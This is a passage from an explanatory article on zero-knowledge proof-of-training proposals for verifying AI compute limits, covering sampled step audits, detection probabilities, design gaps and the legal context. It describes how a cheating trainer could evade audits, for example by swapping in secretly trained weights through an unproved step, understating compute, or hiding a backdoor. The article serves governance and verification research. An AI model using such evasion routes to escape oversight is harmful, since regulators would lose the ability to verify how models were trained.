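Even these may not cover a whole ordinary training step, because the calculation assumes a small batch of 2,048 tokens. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token. That gives 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step in a run of 100,000 steps. The auditor would therefore have to sample parts of each batch as well, which gives a cheating trainer another place to hide false calculations.

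Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, in mid-2029. They list 13 open problems, and the schedule depends on coordinated progress in several fields. A co-author of the proposal writes in a research funding request on Manifund, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, that the most likely failure is finding no protocol that is both secure and affordable.

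### From sampled steps to the whole run

If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, she will miss all the false ones in only about one of every 23,000 audits, assuming that checking a false step always exposes it. If only one of 100,000 steps is false, the same 1,000 checks have a 1% chance of including it.

As with other sampled proofs, the trainer could use a single unproved step to swap in the weights of a model it trained secretly elsewhere. The messages between the machines may still look normal, and the published hashes would still form a chain. Only a proof of that step would show that the new weights do not follow from the old ones.

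The same problem applies within a step. A trainer who altered 0.1% of the entries in a matrix would have about a 1% chance of escaping detection if the auditor sampled 4,605 entries. To reduce that chance to 1 in 10²⁰, the auditor would need to sample about 46,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their guarantee as "detection-grade". They mention recursive proofs of every step as a possible upgrade, but these would require the computation that sampling avoids. The sample supports the claim that most of the run followed the specification, but it can't rule out a backdoor or a single swap of weights.

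### What the design leaves out

The proposal covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small router chooses which of many sub-networks process each token. The trainer would have to commit to and prove these choices, which also change the traffic between machines.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily after pre-training, is also outside the design, because the trainer can't commit to the examples beforehand. The proof would have to show that a committed version of the model produced each example from a committed random seed, and that the trainer scored it by the stated rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can check the answers.

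Training across several data centres raises the question of who controls the network, because different organisations may own different parts of it. The taps also can't capture traffic between processors inside one machine. Baker and colleagues note that observing all communication between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it packaged with the chips.

### Enforcing a limit on compute

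Sampling is better suited to a rule about the total amount of computing. A trainer who wants to exceed such a limit by a wide margin has to hide a great deal of work, not a single step. In the proposal, the trainer commits to a maximum before the run, and every step proof includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t ≤ maximum

A trainer could understate the total by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A model with wider layers has more weights, so its Merkle tree has the wrong shape, and opening one initial weight can expose this. Extra layers break the links between the published hashes. Extra steps produce exchanges that the network device counts.

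Extra data show up as training examples that are missing from the committed dataset. If the trainer secretly uses α times as much data as it declared, the chance that at least one of Q random checks finds a missing example is

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting that a model was trained on twice the declared data, while detecting 10% more data with the same confidence takes 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all these checks would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

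This count begins with the committed initial weights, but the present design doesn't prove where they came from. A trainer could start from a model it had already trained in secret, and the total would still begin at zero. The weight swap described above would also get around the limit. To prevent both, the auditor needs to know that the trainer has no undeclared machines, which no proof about a declared run can show. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden machines with methods such as chip tracking, inspections, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

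The same protocol could enforce a ban on a reinforcement-learning phase, or a limit on how much of the training data a public classifier flags as dangerous. Rules about data need more checks, because a trainer could hide forbidden content in the committed dataset without changing the amount of computation.

### Compute and capability

Even a perfectly enforced compute limit would not fully control what models can do. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on training operations may not fully achieve its aim, such as preventing harmful capabilities.

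They also expect violations to become easier over time, because chips are improving and developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. They suggest policymakers reassess their thresholds periodically and use verification mainly to oversee the most advanced systems while society prepares defences.

Compute is still practical to regulate. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which Baker and colleagues consider easier to account for than data or algorithms. They also note that, other things being equal, a small difference in training compute tends to make only a small difference in performance, so a trainer who slightly exceeded a limit would probably gain little.

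### Does any law require such a proof?

No law in force appears to require a cryptographic proof of training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A US executive order from 2023 used 10²⁶ for a similar purpose, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on self-reporting.

A proof could support the European rule without changing it, but a developer has little legal reason to spend millions of dollars on one. The case for proofs is stronger under a future treaty, because a government can't order a foreign rival to open its data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the technology has to exist before negotiations begin, because states are unlikely to agree to checks that nobody can perform. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without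 a system for verifying compliance.
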